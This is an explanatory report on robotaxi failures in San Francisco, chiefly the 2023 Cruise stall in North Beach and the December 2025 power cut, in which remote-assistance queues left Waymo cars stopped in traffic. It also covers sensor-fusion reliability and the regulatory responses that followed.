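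The reason for the loss depends on which pictures contained the noise, and Savva and colleagues do not specify this. If both the colour and infrared pictures did, the two detectors failed together. If only the colour pictures did, the infrared detector should have worked as before, and the loss would come from the way the system combined the boxes. A rule that always prefers infrared where boxes overlap does not adjust for which camera is currently more reliable. Zhao and colleagues' system weights each sensor by its estimated uncertainty, which addresses this problem only if the estimates are accurate in bad conditions.

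The overlap rule also depends on accurate timing and alignment. If two boxes of equal size are offset by a third of their width, their overlap falls to 50%. A car 4.5 metres long crossing the view at 15 metres per second moves a third of its length in a tenth of a second. The delays and misalignments in *FaultGene*'s tests could therefore break the match between two sensors even when both work perfectly.

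GuardAI also uses cameras as a backup for satellite navigation. The software compares the view from a vehicle with a satellite picture of the area and corrects the estimated position. In tests on driving data, it reduced a starting error of 8 metres by over 66%, one of 10 metres by 50%, and one of 15 metres by about 20%. It should therefore begin correcting before the position has drifted far.

Two sensors exposed to the same conditions can be much less safe than their separate error rates suggest. In a constructed example, each sensor misses 5% of obstacles in clear weather and 80% in dense fog, which is present 5% of the time. Each sensor then misses 8.75% of obstacles overall. If their errors were always independent, both would miss the same obstacle 0.8% of the time. But even if the errors are independent within each kind of weather, both miss it 3.4% of the time, almost all of it in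 fog. An average over all weather hides this, so engineers need to test the sensors together in each condition.

When both sensors degrade, the vehicle can still slow down, which reduces the distance at which it needs to detect an obstacle. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in time from about 114 km/h if it detects obstacles at 100 metres. If fog cuts the detection distance to 30 metres, the limit falls to about 58 km/h, and the car can adjust its speed only if it detects that its range has shrunk.

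## Robotaxis that stopped when they needed remote help

A robotaxi has no driver to take over when its software can't handle a situation on the road. It can slow down or stop, and it can ask a person in an operations centre for help over the mobile network. Robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco in August 2023 and December 2025. Each time, the operator blamed delays in communication between the cars and its staff, although the operator in the 2023 case later changed its explanation.

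### Advice from an operations centre

Remote assistants advise a vehicle's software rather than drive the vehicle. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey that staff at the truck company Aurora can only give information or advice, and that the truck's software follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. Waymo's letter to Markey from the same month describes a similar arrangement for its robotaxis. Each request goes to a free agent trained for that kind of question, who might assess a scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. The agent then returns to a common pool, and nobody watches a particular car continuously.

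Waymo says about 70 agents are on duty worldwide, roughly half of them in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that this number includes the team that deals with collisions and emergency services, and that the fleet has 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, though not all the cars are on the road at once. The figures date from February 2026, and Waymo has not said how many agents were on duty during the December incident.

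The median one-way delay for messages between a car and a centre is about 150 milliseconds for American centres and about 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. In its letter, Waymo says only that a complete answer, including the agent's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. In most cases the car resolves its question before the answer arrives. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often staff help their cars, so outsiders can't calculate how busy the agents normally are.

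### Cruise in North Beach

On 11 August 2023, about ten cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped in the North Beach district and blocked streets. The day before, state regulators had authorized Cruise and Waymo to continue their services, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026).

Cruise first blamed wireless bandwidth, saying that load on the network during a music festival in Golden Gate Park had delayed its connection to the cars. Days later it blamed pedestrians who had interfered with the cars.

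Both explanations leave questions unanswered. A festival crowd mainly overloads nearby base stations, and the park is across the city from North Beach. The delay could have spread further if the crowd also overloaded equipment that serves the whole city. A pedestrian can stop a car by stepping in front of it, but stopping ten cars takes several people or a street where the first car traps the others. Both causes may also have acted together, with pedestrians stopping the cars and a slow connection delaying the help the cars needed to move again.

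Connection logs could settle the question by showing whether the cars lost contact before or after they stopped. Without them, the incident is weak evidence that a congested radio network can immobilize a fleet. Cruise can no longer investigate it. According to a Reuters analysis in the Cyprus Mail, regulators revoked the company's permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian later in 2023, and it eventually ceased operations.

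### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. About 130,000 customers lost power, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it began operating and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

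Waymo (2026) gave the Public Utilities Commission a timeline in January. The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also gives the views of the fire, police and emergency management departments. The table combines Waymo's timeline with the city's account.

| Time | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First dark signals detected | Waymo |
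| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that blocks the way | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
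| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about robotaxis | SFMTA |

The car at the substation blocked the firefighters more than two hours before the surge, so the backlog can't explain it. Waymo told the Commission that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in those first hours. Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once, because empty cars still had to cross dark intersections to reach a depot.

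Meanwhile, emergency services had trouble reaching Waymo. Dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

### Counting the stopped cars

Waymo at first kept its figures confidential (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026) but disclosed some of them three weeks later. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car "cannot proceed" without outside help, an average of almost two per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

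In more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the car in the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports more than 60. Some of these cars had parked out of the way of traffic. The total includes delays caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour, so not all of the stops show a failure at a dark signal.

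The total doesn't measure how much harm the stops did, because a two-minute pause at the kerb counts the same as a car that would block an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo has not published the location or duration of each stop. City records list 42 separate robotaxi incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these figures a significant undercount because its staff prioritised keeping services running over writing reports. But it also finds it hard to separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the power cut.

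### Requests that arrive together

An operator can serve thousands of cars with a few dozen agents because the cars rarely need help at the same moment. One car may need help with a double-parked van, and another with roadworks an hour later. In a power cut, every car in the area meets the same unfamiliar condition at once, so their requests for help are no longer spread out. A robotaxi's fallback depends on an agent being free, whereas a base station can switch automatically to a conventional receiver no matter how many others do the same.

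Suppose 70 remote agents serve 3,000 cars and take 30 seconds per request, so they can clear 140 requests a minute. If each car sends a request every half hour on average, independently of the others, about 100 requests arrive per minute, with a standard deviation of 10. More than 140 requests arrive in fewer than one in 10,000 minutes, so there is almost never a long wait.

If a power cut raises the rate to 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 requests every minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue waits more than four minutes for an agent. When the rate returns to 100 a minute, the agents need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog. Transmission adds only a fraction of a second to each car's wait.

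The published figures suggest that the real queue was more complicated. If the cars crossed 7,000 dark signals between noon and the suspension of service at 5:55 pm, they averaged about 20 crossings a minute. Even if every crossing had required a confirmation, ten agents could have kept up by spending 30 seconds on each. If all 829 cars had requested help at once, 70 agents working at that pace would have cleared the requests in six minutes. Such a queue alone would not have held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

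Several things could have made the load on remote agents worse. The peak rate may have been much higher than the average, and the count of 7,000 leaves out signals that cars failed to cross. Some of the 70 agents handle other cities or lack the training for certain requests. Answers may also have taken much longer than 30 seconds on gridlocked streets. At five minutes each, 70 agents can clear only 14 requests a minute, less than the average rate of crossings.

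In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises another possibility, that the company may have had a poor system for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests when there are too many. He has observed this problem across the industry. He also noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. In a line of five cars, answering the last one's request doesn't help until the first has moved. A system that treats each car as independent could use its agents' time on the four trapped cars while more cars stop behind them and send their own requests.

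### Whether the mobile network failed

Power cuts can also disable mobile base stations once their backup batteries run down, so a loss of coverage was plausible. Smith raised this possibility, but explicitly as speculation. Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests and mentions no network failure in its filing. SFMTA mentions communications outages only as a kind of disaster that companies should plan for.

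The surge in requests is evidence that much of the network was working, because agents can't receive requests from cars that have lost their connection. Some streets may still have had poor coverage, but confirming that would require connection records.

The cars might have responded better if they had lost their connection completely. Waymo told Markey that a car that can't maintain a stable connection will look for a safe place to pull over. At the dark signals, according to Waymo's filing, cars with unanswered requests waited for an agent. As Waymo describes its design, a long queue for agents doesn't trigger the fallback while the connection is working.

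### When stopping creates a hazard

Stopping is usually the cautious choice for a single car, because a car that enters a dark intersection at the wrong moment may hit someone at speed, while waiting tends only to delay the drivers behind. But the balance of risks depends on where the car stops, how long it stays there and how many other cars have stopped.

If a lane carries 600 vehicles an hour, or ten a minute, and a robotaxi blocks it for the four minutes of the example above, about 40 vehicles collect behind it. At 7 metres each, they form a line 280 metres long, which blocks other intersections in a dense street grid. If several parallel streets are also blocked, a fire engine has no way around. The delay endangers people waiting for the fire engine, even though the passenger in the stopped car is fairly safe.

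A minimal risk condition is the state a car should reach when it can't complete its trip. A car with level 4 automation must reach this state without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard should set minimum requirements for this state. In Smith's view, a robotaxi that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

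Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if a specialist does not respond to a request for any reason, for example by pulling off the freeway. A robotaxi could apply the same principle by starting a timer with each request. If no answer comes within, say, 20 seconds, it could turn into a side street or park before the intersection. The car would have to send its request before it reaches the stop line, while it still has enough room, because it may have no safe manoeuvre left once traffic has closed in around it.

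Driving on without confirmation is also risky, but the person confirming can be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

### Waymo's changes

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for spikes in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out and send this information to its cars. Wang reports that at a city hearing on 2 March, the product manager Chinmay Jain said cars encountering dark signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also told the hearing that it had increased training for hotline staff and introduced a way to prioritize urgent problems. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes another manager, Sam Cooper, who admitted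 that the company "did not perform well" in answering the city's calls.

Reducing the number of requests is an effective way to prevent a queue. In the constructed example, the operator would need 100 agents instead of 70 to keep up with 200 requests a minute. Telling the cars about the outage would answer their shared question once instead of hundreds of times, and 70 agents could keep up if this removed at least 60 of the 200 requests.

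However, the remedy covers only a condition that someone has recognized and marked. It also creates a new way for many cars to make the same mistake. If power returns to half the region but the marker stays in place, cars in that half will treat working signals as four-way stops unless they give their own view of the lights priority over the message. Waymo has not published a test of this case.

### Critics and regulators

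Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the failure was in operations management, not the cars' software. The available figures mostly support this, since the cars crossed thousands of dark traffic signals. But making a car wait for an answer is a software design decision, so the operational and software causes are hard to separate.

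Koopman told Reuters that regulators should require proof that a company can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations that include backup capacity for catastrophic failures. Both want additional permit requirements once a fleet exceeds a certain size. Smith wants companies and local officials to plan together for lost communications, overloaded agents and blocked roads. SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans, to have companies test them in exercises with city agencies, and to give cities access to data on stopped cars.

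California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* states that companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and that local emergency officials can electronically order cars out of an area. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies have two minutes to comply with such an order, and violations can lead to permit restriction or suspension. Part of the package implements an earlier state law, so the power cut was not the only reason for it. The new rules also cover remote operation,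 according to a California State Assembly committee paper.

These limits would have made the 53-minute phone call a violation, but answering the phone doesn't get a stopped car moving. An order to leave the area also has little effect on a car that is already trapped in traffic or waiting for remote help.

The Public Utilities Commission has moved more slowly on this subject. Its proposed decision of 4 September 2026 covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, airports and other administrative matters. The table of contents lists nothing on emergency planning, which SFMTA had asked the Commission to consider early. The Commission could vote on the proposal as early as 8 October, and its wider proceeding remains open. Senator Edward J. Markey's report found no federal standard for how long communication with remote staff may take, and his office announced a bill that would set one, along with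 requirements for agents' qualifications and for reporting.

### Two more incidents in 2026

On 4 July 2026, fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge drew heavy traffic, and dozens of Waymo cars became stuck nearby. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. Tow trucks had to remove some of them, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The traffic signals stayed lit this time, so the event did not test Waymo's main remedy, and neither report blames remote assistance. The event again showed that one cause can disable many cars at once, because a traffic jam drains the batteries of all the cars caught in it.

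On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm after several of its cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (Focal News, 2026) adds that state regulators had barred the fleet from California freeways the day before because of a series of safety incidents. That claim comes from a small local outlet and needs confirmation from the regulators.

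A blackout marker doesn't help a car judge the depth of water on a road. The operator would need a similar marker for flooded streets, or would have to recall the cars before they reach those streets. Storms are usually forecast, so the operator has more time to act than it had after the substation fire.
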